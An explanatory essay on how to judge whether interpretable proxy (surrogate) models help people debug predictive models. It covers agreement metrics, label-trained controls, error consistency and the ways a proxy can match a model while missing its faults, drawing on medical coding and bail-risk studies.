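# Judging an interpretable proxy by whether it helps people debug a predictive model

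## What an interpretable proxy is and what debugging asks of it

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a patient's record or the words of an email, and returns a prediction. Many of the models that predict best are too large to read. A random forest, for instance, is a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, or average their answers if the answer is a number. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) set out to explain forests of 500 trees each. A person can follow one path down one tree but can't keep track of 500 trees at once, so it is hard to find out why the forest gets a case wrong.

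An interpretable proxy is a much smaller model trained to imitate a predictive model, so that people can read the small one in place of the large one. Many papers call it a surrogate, or a student that learns from a teacher. The idea is old by the standards of the field. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1995 method for extracting a readable model from a neural network, as an early example.

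### Making a proxy

To build an interpretable proxy, you run the predictive model on every row of a dataset, then train a simple model to reproduce the predictions, ignoring the true answers. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, does this in a few lines of Python by training a neural network, labeling the data with it, and fitting a tree to those labels instead of the real ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues call the procedure oracle coaching. It needs no access to the model's internals, so anything that returns predictions can serve as the oracle.

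The result depends on the form of the simple model. A linear model gives each input variable a weight and adds the weighted values. A small decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. At each point, the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the oracle's different outputs, and it stops when the groups get too small. A rule list is a sequence of conditions such as "age over 65 and weight over 50", and the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. In the 2026 comparison, every final group in a tree had to hold at least a tenth of the training data, which kept most of the tree proxies below ten decisions.

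Ten decisions can't reproduce everything that 500 trees do. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the designer's aim as minimising the mismatch between proxy and model on a chosen set of inputs, plus λ times the proxy's complexity. A large λ favours a shorter tree that imitates the model less closely.

The "chosen set of inputs" matters as much as λ. A global proxy imitates the model on all inputs, so it may smooth over a region where the model behaves differently, which is a problem if the errors are in that region. A local proxy imitates the model only near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. LIME makes variants of one input by removing some of its words or image patches, runs the model on each variant, and fits a short linear model to the outputs, counting the closest variants most. The user gets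 a few words or patches with their weights, which are valid for that input and its neighbourhood.

An interpretable proxy describes a separate model that makes the predictions, as when a small decision tree describes a random forest. A hospital could instead train the tree on true patient outcomes and let it make the predictions, as Cynthia Rudin has urged for high-stakes decisions. Anyone reading that tree would be reading the system itself. *SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019) is an in-between case. It uses a complex model to work out better input features, then replaces that model with a simple one trained on those features. The paper calls the complex model the surrogate, though the term usually refers to the simple one.

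### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

Agreement is how closely the proxy's outputs match the model's on given inputs. It can be measured, for example, as the share of test cases on which both return the same label. Many papers call this fidelity. Faithfulness, a stronger property, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating faithfulness and plausibility. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

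A medical example shows how agreement, plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. Suppose a model learned to rely on the ID, and nearly all the patients with low numbers also had a cough. One proxy tree splits on the cough and matches the model on 97 cases in 100. A doctor would find this tree plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model relies on the ID. Another tree splits on the ID number and also matches on 97 in 100. It looks absurd, but it is faithful and reveals the model's reliance on the ID.

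This can happen outside invented examples. In one of their simulations, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that the method whose predictions came closest to the forest's used a rather different set of variables from the forest's. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, go further, arguing that no proxy deserves credit for full fidelity because it usually works differently from its target. Tree ensembles are a partial exception. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that software can compile any random forest into a single tree that gives the same output on every input, though the tree is not guaranteed to be readable.

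### Four steps of debugging

In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) found that researchers use "bug" to mean a coding mistake, a puzzling individual error, or contamination anywhere in the pipeline that leads the model to predict wrongly or to learn associations that cause errors. The last sense is the useful one for proxies, and "fault" is a plainer name for it. A common fault is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation. This is a signal, such as the patient ID, that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task.

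Researchers also disagree on where debugging stops. Some define it as finding the cause of an error, while others, as in the survey, also require fixing it. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices repairing machine-learning code, divides the work into diagnosing causes, identifying solutions and validating the improvement. Its participants already knew that their script was faulty. Outside a study, somebody has to notice the fault first, so debugging has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, changing the model or its data, and checking the result.

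A text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined shows how a proxy could help people notice a fault. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem. But the LIME explanation of a single post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. A proxy can help in this way when the fault shows up as an input that a knowledgeable person would find odd. A fault that involved many sensible-looking inputs, each with a small effect, would be much harder to spot.

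The proxy's explanation narrowed the search by showing the researchers which word to count, but the counts had to come from the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Finding the cause also took a person who knew why the word was there.

A proxy helps least directly with the repair itself. Deleting "Posting" from the proxy doesn't change the classifier. Someone has to use the finding to change the model, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni group the options into adjusting the model's parameters, improving the training data, and influencing the training process. Ribeiro's team improved the training data for another newsgroup classifier. Crowdworkers read explanations of ten predictions and picked out words that should not matter, and the team removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did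 this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round.

The next step is to check the repair. This is harder than in ordinary programming because, as *Who's the Leader?* points out, people usually don't know how well a model should do on a given dataset. Shortcuts make it even harder. If the held-out posts contain the same telltale words as the training posts, a classifier that stops using them may well score lower on the old test while working better elsewhere. A proxy may help here too, since someone can train a new one on the repaired model's outputs and see whether "Posting" still affects its predictions. A result showing that it doesn't is reassuring only if the new proxy is faithful.

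The claim that a proxy helps with "debugging" is therefore too vague to test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, want researchers to name the particular fault. For an image model that reports a tennis racket when it sees a person, they narrow the task from debugging to detecting spurious correlations, and then to detecting reliance on an object that tends to appear with the target. They treat objects that tend to be absent when the target is present as a separate case, because the two appear together too rarely to learn much from. Success on one fault is weak evidence of success on another. The survey describes a debugging tool that gave only global explanations and worked better on gross faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as a shift from one type of product review to another.

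### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out the standard scheme for testing interpretability, which has three levels that differ in who takes part and what they do.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. For a proxy, that could mean the engineers who maintain a fraud model using it to track down an actual error. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.
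- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, say what would have to change in an input to flip the prediction, or look at an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Performance on the prediction task measures simulatability.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal score that stands in for quality, such as agreement or the depth of a tree.

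Evaluations lower on the list are much less expensive, but good results from them are weaker evidence of usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and they argue that in general a claim should match its evaluation. Agreement of 95% shows that a proxy imitates the model well, but a claim that the proxy helps people debug needs a downstream evaluation, which judges the explanation by how well someone performs a task with it.

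Better user performance on a downstream task is evidence that an explanation helps with that task, but like agreement, it can't replace a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions about when to rely on the model. But the highlights are useless for finding the cause of an error, because they have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

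Nine years after that scheme appeared, most evaluation is still at the level that involves no people. For *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 77% as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, and only 11% as including a study with users. These figures are rough because they record what papers claim, and the team manually checked only 25 answers, agreeing with 88% of them. Even so, no plausible error rate would mean that most of the surveyed papers included a user study. The survey also leaves out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

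Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had wanted explanations for debugging. Fifteen did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, and only four had run a user study. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Explanations may work even when nobody measures them properly, or people who like explanations may be more likely to answer surveys about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues raise the second possibility.

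They want the field to put definitions and evaluation ahead of further methods, and to treat every automatic score as a hypothesis that someone must check against performance on a specific task. They consider the objection that deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did fine, and reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, while explainability has none. This seems right, and it applies to proxies too. Agreement looks like a signal of progress because it can be measured and improved, but whether people find more faults as it rises has to be tested separately.

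### What an experiment has to settle

Anyone testing a proxy as a debugging aid must decide what the user is supposed to do with it. Spotting a fault in a model, identifying its cause and choosing a repair are different tasks, and a proxy might help with one but not the others.

The experimenter could score either the user's answer or the repaired model. Grading answers requires knowing the right one, which for a naturally occurring fault nobody may know. Experimenters therefore use planted faults, which are defects they introduce on purpose. Chen and colleagues sketch how this would work for the tennis racket. They would build some datasets in which two objects artificially appear together and others in which they don't, confirm which models learned the artificial association, and see whether users can identify those models using the explanations.

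A score also needs a baseline. The basic measure is uplift, which is performance with the explanation minus performance without it, all else equal. Uplift can mislead, because people may try harder when they have something to look at. A placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model, controls for this. A second control is a label-trained model, which has the same form and size as the proxy but is trained on the true labels and never on the original model's outputs. If users debug equally well with this control, their success doesn't depend on the proxy's imitation of the original model. Mairhöfer and colleagues included a label-trained tree for reference, and on noisy digit recognition its predictions were closer to the forest's than those of any proxy they tried.

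The final question is whether the proxy should change when users correct it. Suppose a user viewing a proxy for the newsgroup classifier reports that the word "Posting" should not count. Removing the word from the proxy immediately would make the proxy inaccurate, because the classifier still relies on that word. The proxy would stay accurate if the word remained until the classifier was retrained, but the user would see no effect from the correction until then.

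## How agreement with the original model is measured

A researcher compares the model and the proxy on a set of inputs, preferably ones not used to train either, and the resulting agreement score holds only for those inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that most surrogates only have to match the model on a finite set of instances.

Earlier studies often skipped the case-by-case comparison. In their 2019 survey, Yang and colleagues found that researchers mainly judged a proxy's fidelity by the gap between its predictive performance and the model's. But two models can both have 50% accuracy and misclassify completely different samples, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Someone debugging one of those models would find none of its errors by studying the other's.

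### The common scores

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for case x, g(x) is the proxy's output, and n is the number of cases. The simplest score is the share of matching predictions:

agreement = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

This score ignores the model's confidence. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". The score also carries very little information when one answer is rare. Suppose a model picks 15 of 8,922 billing codes for a hospital note. A proxy that never picks a code matches the model on 8,907 of the 8,922 decisions, or 99.8%.

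If the model returns a probability or another number, the average squared error keeps more of the information:

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

A raw squared error is hard to judge, because its size depends on how much the model's outputs vary in the first place. R² divides by that variation:

R² = 1 − D(g, f) / (variance of f)

An R² of 1 means the proxy matches the model's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the model's average output. Because R² measures the proxy's errors relative to the variation in the model's outputs, it can be low on a narrow group of similar cases, where the outputs barely vary, even though the errors are small.

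Squared error and R² are both averages, so the region with the most test cases dominates them. Burger fitted local proxies at 50 inputs near a neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the input each proxy was meant to explain.

Rank correlation compares only the order in which the two models place the cases. Spearman's version replaces each output with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of case pairs that the two models order the same way minus the share they order differently. If the original model gives three patients risks of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and the proxy gives them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the rank correlation is perfect, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the original model flags two patients and the proxy flags none.

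AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, usually measures accuracy. To measure agreement instead, the researcher treats the original model's yes-or-no decisions as the right answers. AUC is then the probability that the proxy gives a higher score to a random case the model accepted than to one it rejected. Scoring at random would give 0.5. Like rank correlation, AUC doesn't show where the proxy's cut-off should be. It also leaves out how confident the model was in each decision.

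AUC can be averaged over many labels in two ways. Macro AUC averages the AUCs of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro AUC pools every decision, so a proxy can score well just by giving common labels higher scores than rare ones, regardless of the case. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists R², AUC and rank correlation as standard options for measuring fidelity. When used this way, none of them takes the true answers into account, which is a problem.

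### A proxy for medical coding

In Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, the model is DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters. It reads an intensive-care patient's discharge summary and estimates, for each of 8,922 standard diagnosis and procedure codes, the probability that the code belongs in the patient's record. The proxy is one linear regression per code, which predicts the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability for that code from the words in the summary.

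Each regression has about 50,000 weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. A person can read the words with the largest weights for one code, but nobody could read the weights for all the codes, which number about 446 million before training pushes many of them to zero.

The follow-up paper, *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022), added proxies for two more neural networks: HAN, which predicts the full set of codes, and TransICD, which predicts the 50 most common. Both versions include a control trained on the labels, here a logistic regression that predicts the true codes from the same words. The table shows how closely the proxy and the control agree with each model's decisions. F1 accounts for both the codes that the proxy misses and those it wrongly adds, and a score of 1 is perfect.

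| Original model | Macro AUC, proxy / control | Micro AUC, proxy / control | Micro F1, proxy / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.980 / 0.734 | 0.995 / 0.936 | 0.416 / 0.353 |
| HAN | 0.975 / 0.885 | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.454 / 0.511 |
| TransICD | 0.960 / 0.894 | 0.960 / 0.927 | 0.592 / 0.580 |

Whether the proxy agrees with DR-CAML depends on the score used. The DR-CAML row looks like a success on macro AUC, but on macro F1, which the table leaves out, the same proxy gets 0.052 against the same DR-CAML decisions. For each code, the proxy puts the notes in nearly the right order but fails to reproduce the decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. The 2021 paper reasonably attributes this in part to the proxy's outputs not being proper probabilities.

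The correlations are less usable because the 2021 and 2022 versions disagree. In the 2021 version, the proxy has a Spearman correlation of 0.498 with DR-CAML and a Pearson correlation of 0.794. In the 2022 version, these two numbers are swapped. Kendall's correlation is 0.608 in both. Spearman's correlation is normally larger than Kendall's, so the 2022 version is probably right about the proxy.

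### Two models that learned the same task

In the HAN row, the control reaches a micro AUC of 0.994 without having seen any of HAN's outputs. The proxy, which was trained only on those outputs, reaches 0.997. On micro F1, the control agrees with HAN better than the proxy does. A table caption in the 2022 paper names HAN as the model the control matches surprisingly well, but the main text names TransICD.

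HAN and the control agree because both learned to assign medical codes from the same notes. If a summary mentions pneumonia repeatedly, both will give the pneumonia code a high score, as would any other competent system. Their agreement shows that they learned the same task, but it doesn't show that the control can be used to find out why HAN made a mistake.

Part of the 0.994 probably comes from pooling, since both models give common codes higher scores. The proxy still leads by 0.090 on macro AUC, so it learned something about HAN beyond what the labels alone provide.

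Large language models show the same effect. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an open model could stand in for a closed one, using surrogates that had not been trained on the other model's outputs. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model leaned towards yes. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718, but it fell to 0.498 among questions whose true answer was yes and 0.407 among those whose true answer was no. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from both models saying yes to one group and no to the other.

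When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, the correlation dropped to about 0.2. Part of that drop comes from the narrower range of outputs, which lowers correlations.

They also measured agreement by deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and recording how far each model's leaning moved. The median squared correlation between the models' movements was 0.451 overall and about 0.43 within each true answer, so it hardly depended on the models sharing an answer. It fell to 0.168 when they deleted single words instead. This kind of agreement is more relevant than matching outputs to anyone using a proxy to find out which inputs matter to a model.

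### The plausibility test

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also tried to find out whether a clinician would find the proxy's explanations informative. Each explanation was a 14-word excerpt from the discharge summary, built around the four-word phrase with the highest average weight. In 2018, the developers of DR-CAML had asked a clinician to rate such excerpts from four systems on 100 notes. Adding the proxy to that comparison wasn't straightforward, because the clinician had rated the four systems side by side and the surviving records didn't show which system had produced each excerpt.

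Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the old ratings and used it in place of the clinician. It predicted the clinician's verdict correctly 67.2% of the time when they held out one excerpt at a time, and 60.6% when they held out all the excerpts from a note together.

The stand-in classifier rated 52 of the proxy's 99 excerpts informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML and 35 for the control. After the team allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the 95% intervals were 34 to 54 for the proxy, 34 to 53 for DR-CAML and 31 to 49 for the control. The team calls the methods "essentially indistinguishable" on this measure. The 2021 version reported 65 for the proxy and the same 48 for DR-CAML, a statistically significant difference. We can infer almost nothing from these ratings about what clinicians would think, because the proxy's lead shrank from 17 points to 4 between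 versions and the classifier is only 67% accurate.

Several things that matter for debugging remain untested. Wood-Doughty and colleagues report no separate score for notes that the neural networks coded wrongly. They also did not delete the words that the proxy weighted heavily to see whether DR-CAML's output changed, or use the proxy to look for a fault. They acknowledge that they tried only one task on one English-language dataset and that new human ratings are necessary. They suggest checking that the proxy and the model agree on a particular prediction before using the proxy to explain it, which anyone debugging a model could start doing immediately.

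### Correcting for shared task knowledge

The easiest correction is to subtract the control's agreement from the proxy's. For DR-CAML that leaves 0.246 of macro AUC, and for HAN 0.003 of micro AUC. Near the top of the scale, though, a small difference may be a large part of what was left to gain. Burger's Target-Model Skill allows for this by comparing the proxy's squared error with that of a reference predictor r:

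skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a proxy that does no better than the reference scores 0. Burger's reference was a constant, the model's average probability over the inputs used to fit the proxy. A control trained on the labels is a stricter reference, because the score then excludes agreement that comes only from learning the task. The same ratio works for AUC if the error is the distance from 1. For HAN's micro AUC, the control's error is 0.006 and the proxy's is half that, so the score is 0.5. Because the figures are rounded to three decimals, the true score could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.62.

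Both corrections depend on a well-trained control, and the control in the coding study was weak. Its macro AUC against the true codes was 0.561, barely better than chance. The DR-CAML proxy scored 0.901 even though it was not trained on the true codes, close to DR-CAML's own 0.906. So the proxy may agree with DR-CAML more than the control does largely because it predicts the true codes better.

This is a general hazard, because a model's probabilities are often better to train on than the labels. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of neural networks with the same architecture and settings, one on a teacher's outputs and one on the true labels. With a tenth of the training data from a 100-class image set, the network trained on labels got 35% right, and the one trained on the teacher's outputs scored about 25 percentage points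 higher. With all the data, the gap was 2 points. A researcher who compares a proxy with its control should therefore train both on plenty of data and report how accurate each is on the real task.

A proxy can also be less accurate at the task than the control. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear proxy to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs, and the proxy matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the proxy scored 0.67, the control (a linear model trained on the true costs) 0.78, and the network 0.87. Higher accuracy than the control therefore can't explain the proxy's agreement with the network. But Eshbaugh doesn't report how well the control agreed with the network, so we can't tell how close it came to 0.92.

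### Agreement on the model's errors

For debugging, the cases that matter most are the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision on each of 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Proxy A matches 880 of the correct decisions and 20 of the 100 errors. Proxy B matches 820 of the correct decisions and 80 of the errors. Both agree with the model on 90% of cases, but Proxy B is much more promising for debugging because it reproduces more of the errors. It is also less accurate than Proxy A, at 84% against 96%, since a proxy can match an error in a yes-or-no decision only by making the same error.

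A proxy can become less accurate as it imitates the original model more closely. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a student network with the same architecture as its teacher imitated the teacher more closely as the training set grew, but its test accuracy fell. A developer who wants a good classifier would choose the student trained on less data, while someone debugging the teacher should probably prefer the closer imitation.

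A related score, error consistency, takes account of accuracy without looking at errors alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. Goel and colleagues give the formula. If two models have accuracies a and b and make their errors independently, the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong should be

expected = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy each will both be right on 81% of cases by chance alone, and both wrong on another 1%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

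k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example above, proxy A gets 0.24 and proxy B gets 0.56, although their plain agreement is identical.

When there are more than two possible answers, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so a proxy could get credit for an error unlike the model's. Goel and colleagues propose a variant that fixes this and also uses the models' probabilities. Error consistency is also undefined if both models are perfect, and zero if exactly one is, however accurate the other may be (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025).

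The label-trained control is still necessary. An ambiguous note may cause every model to make an error, so some errors come from the task rather than the particular model. If the control also makes 60 of the 100 errors, proxy B's 80 are less impressive. A good model also makes few errors, which makes the estimate less precise. A figure of 80% has a margin of about 8 points either way with 100 errors, and about 18 with 20. A shortcut that works on the test set as well as on the training set may produce no test errors, a problem the next section discusses.

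Besides supplying a number to subtract, the control can show how the proxy differs from a model trained on the labels. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a proxy and a label-trained control of the same readable form and compared what each had learned about every input. They used models that add up a separate contribution from each input because there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

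One test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 variables, of which the police said the score used eight. The proxy gave weight only to those eight, while the control, trained on actual outcomes, also gave weight to some of the others. This is better evidence that the proxy imitates the score than a high agreement score would be, because a model that had learned from the outcomes instead would have used different variables. Differences between the proxy and the control are also worth investigating when debugging. They may come from a fault in the original model or just from too few cases in that part of the data.

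### A recent proxy for language models

These corrections are not yet routine. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a proxy for language models that classify text. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and compares each one with a set of learned reference points called prototypes, which it shows to the user as typical sentences from the training data. For example, a sentence about a spotless room in a hotel review has a similarity of 0.92 to the cleanliness prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.87, to the positive score. The user can follow this calculation, but not the neural network that computes the similarities.

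Averaged over four open language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6% of the time. A fuller table in the preprint, *Learning to Explain* (2025), shows a range from 98.7% for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews to 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on sorting encyclopedia entries into people, animals, buildings and natural places. Telling positive hotel reviews from negative ones is easy for most classifiers, so the 98.7% may be high largely because Mistral and ProtoSurE were both right. Wei and colleagues can't rule this out, because they don't report a control trained on the true labels or a separate agreement score for cases the language models got wrong. They also didn't give users a debugging task.

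One test improves on matching labels by testing the language model itself. The sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important was deleted to see whether the model changed its answer. On hotel reviews, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 19.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for SHAP, a widely used method that scores each word's contribution. But a sentence that makes a review positive tends to matter to any model, so a method could do fairly well on this test without capturing anything specific to GPT-4o-mini.

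Chlenski and colleagues tested their surrogate against a simple baseline on questions where one sentence strongly supported the surrogate's answer. The surrogate picked out the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting the words each sentence shared with the question. ProtoSurE's datasets come with true labels, so it would take little extra work to add a baseline by training a second copy on those labels and putting it through the same tests.

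## How a proxy can agree with a model and still miss its faults

Suppose a hospital has a model that labels patients high-risk or low-risk, and tests it on 1,000 records. Forty of the records carry an administrative tag. The model has wrongly learned to label every tagged patient high-risk, and without the tag it would label all 40 low-risk. Someone then trains two proxies. Proxy A ignores the tag, so it disagrees with the model on the 40 tagged records but matches it on the other 960, for an agreement of 96%. Proxy B has a rule that labels tagged patients high-risk, so it matches the model on all 40, but it disagrees on 100 of the other records, for an agreement of 90%.

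Anyone choosing by agreement would pick proxy A and miss the fault, because proxy A doesn't use the tag. But which proxy agrees more with the model depends on the mix of patients. If the same model and proxies were used at another hospital, where 40% of the records carried the tag, proxy A's agreement would fall to 60%. Proxy B would still match the model on every tagged record, and if it disagreed on the same proportion of the rest as before, its agreement would rise to about 94%. The two would tie if about 9% of the records carried the tag.

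A proxy can miss a model's fault in at least four ways. The fault may affect only a few cases. The proxy may use another feature in place of the one the model uses. It may be too simple to express the fault. Or it may match the model only on the kinds of input tested.

### Faults that affect few cases

Burger gives the arithmetic behind the example. If you divide the test cases into groups, then

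overall disagreement = sum over all groups of (the group's share of cases × disagreement within the group)

For proxy A, that is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1, or 0.04. So a proxy that agrees with the model 96% of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 4% of the cases. Burger's local proxies had a milder version of this problem. Their average Target-Model Skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the input they were explaining.

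Reporting agreement separately for each class helps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, credits Moradi and Samwald with doing this in 2021 for datasets with rare classes. Suppose the hospital's model also calls 100 untagged patients high-risk. Proxy A then matches only 100 of the model's 140 high-risk labels, or 71%. That figure is a clear warning, but it doesn't show where to look. Splitting the records by tag would show 0% agreement on the tagged ones, but only someone who already suspected the tag would think to do it.

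*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting where local and global proxies disagree. That would reveal the tag's influence here even if nobody suspected it, because a local proxy fitted around a tagged record would give the tag a large weight and proxy A gives it none. But somebody still has to pick a tagged record, and a person who checks 20 records at random has about a 44% chance of picking no tagged ones.

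### Features that stand in for the real cause

Suppose every tagged patient came from one ward, and every patient from that ward was tagged. A proxy that used the ward would then get the same score as one that used the tag on any measure of agreement with the model computed from those records. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gives a small example in which two inputs always have the same value. The model predicts yes when the second input is zero or more, and the explanation predicts yes when the first is, so they agree on every case while using different inputs.

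They also work out when this can happen without an exact duplicate. Suppose some features, such as race, are forbidden, and define three quantities:

- d is how often the best readable proxy disagrees with the model when it can use any feature.
- r is how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the original.
- a is the extra disagreement from explaining that second model without the forbidden features.

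Some readable proxy that never mentions the forbidden features then disagrees with the original model on at most d + 2r + a of the cases. If d and r are both 1% and a is 0.5%, there must be an innocent-looking proxy that agrees with the model on at least 96.5% of cases. r is small whenever other features, such as zip code, reveal the forbidden ones.

To see how such proxies affect people, Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and considered earlier jail terms and missed court dates the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two most relevant features. The model was a set of readable rules, so some participants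 could judge it directly. Each of 41 participants saw either the model or one of three proxies, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Proxy with race, gender and both relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Proxy with none of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
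| Proxy with the relevant features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Everyone received instructions warning that the explanations were only correlational, but most people still trusted a model whose race and gender rules they could not see. The proxy that revealed those rules and the one that led to the most trust differed by 0.7 points in their agreement with the model, which is too small a difference to serve as a warning.

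The study had only about ten people in each condition. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed the proxies to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary method would produce a misleading proxy by accident. But nothing obvious would prevent this. When two features predict the model's output equally well, a tree-building algorithm may pick the one the model doesn't use.

In a follow-up, six other participants could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the group was tiny and the approach depends on someone thinking to ask about race.

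A developer could also hide a fault on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone, yet both explanation tools mostly ranked harmless features as the most important.

### Proxies that are too simple to express the fault

Some proxies can't include the tag rule, however important it is to understanding the model. If 4% of the training records carry the tag, a tree built under the one-tenth limit that Mairhöfer and colleagues used can't put them in a group of their own. Lowering the limit would allow the rule, but also many other small groups, which would make the tree harder to read.

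A penalty on complexity has a similar effect. A rule that covers 4% of the cases can raise agreement by at most four percentage points, so it is among the first to be cut when the designer asks for a shorter tree.

The proxy's form matters as well as its size. Suppose the model uses the tag only for patients over 65. A proxy that adds up a separate contribution from each feature must give the tag the same weight at every age, which would be too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. A reader would see the tag in the proxy but wrongly conclude that it affects predictions for patients of all ages.

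Simplifying a network's internal activity can also remove one feature and leave another untouched. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) describe a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. They kept only the directions along which the network's internal activity varied most. With two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. Someone who looked at the two-direction version would conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

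Eshbaugh's linear proxy for insurance costs could hide a fault in the same way, because it left out whatever made the network more accurate.

### Inputs unlike the ones used for testing

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals on new kinds of input. They used small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each proxy was a copy of the original network with one part made coarser, rather than a separately trained tree, so it was more likely than most proxies to behave like the original.

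In the main task, the network had to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. It had to look back past the pairs already closed to find the latest open bracket. Friedman and colleagues trained it on 200,000 strings and scored it on closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. They simplified the 32-number vectors that the network uses to look back by keeping only the directions in which those vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

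With four directions, the coarse copy made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original still got nearly everything right, but the copy often gave different answers. The analysis suggested that the copy had kept information about whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost some of the finer information about depth.

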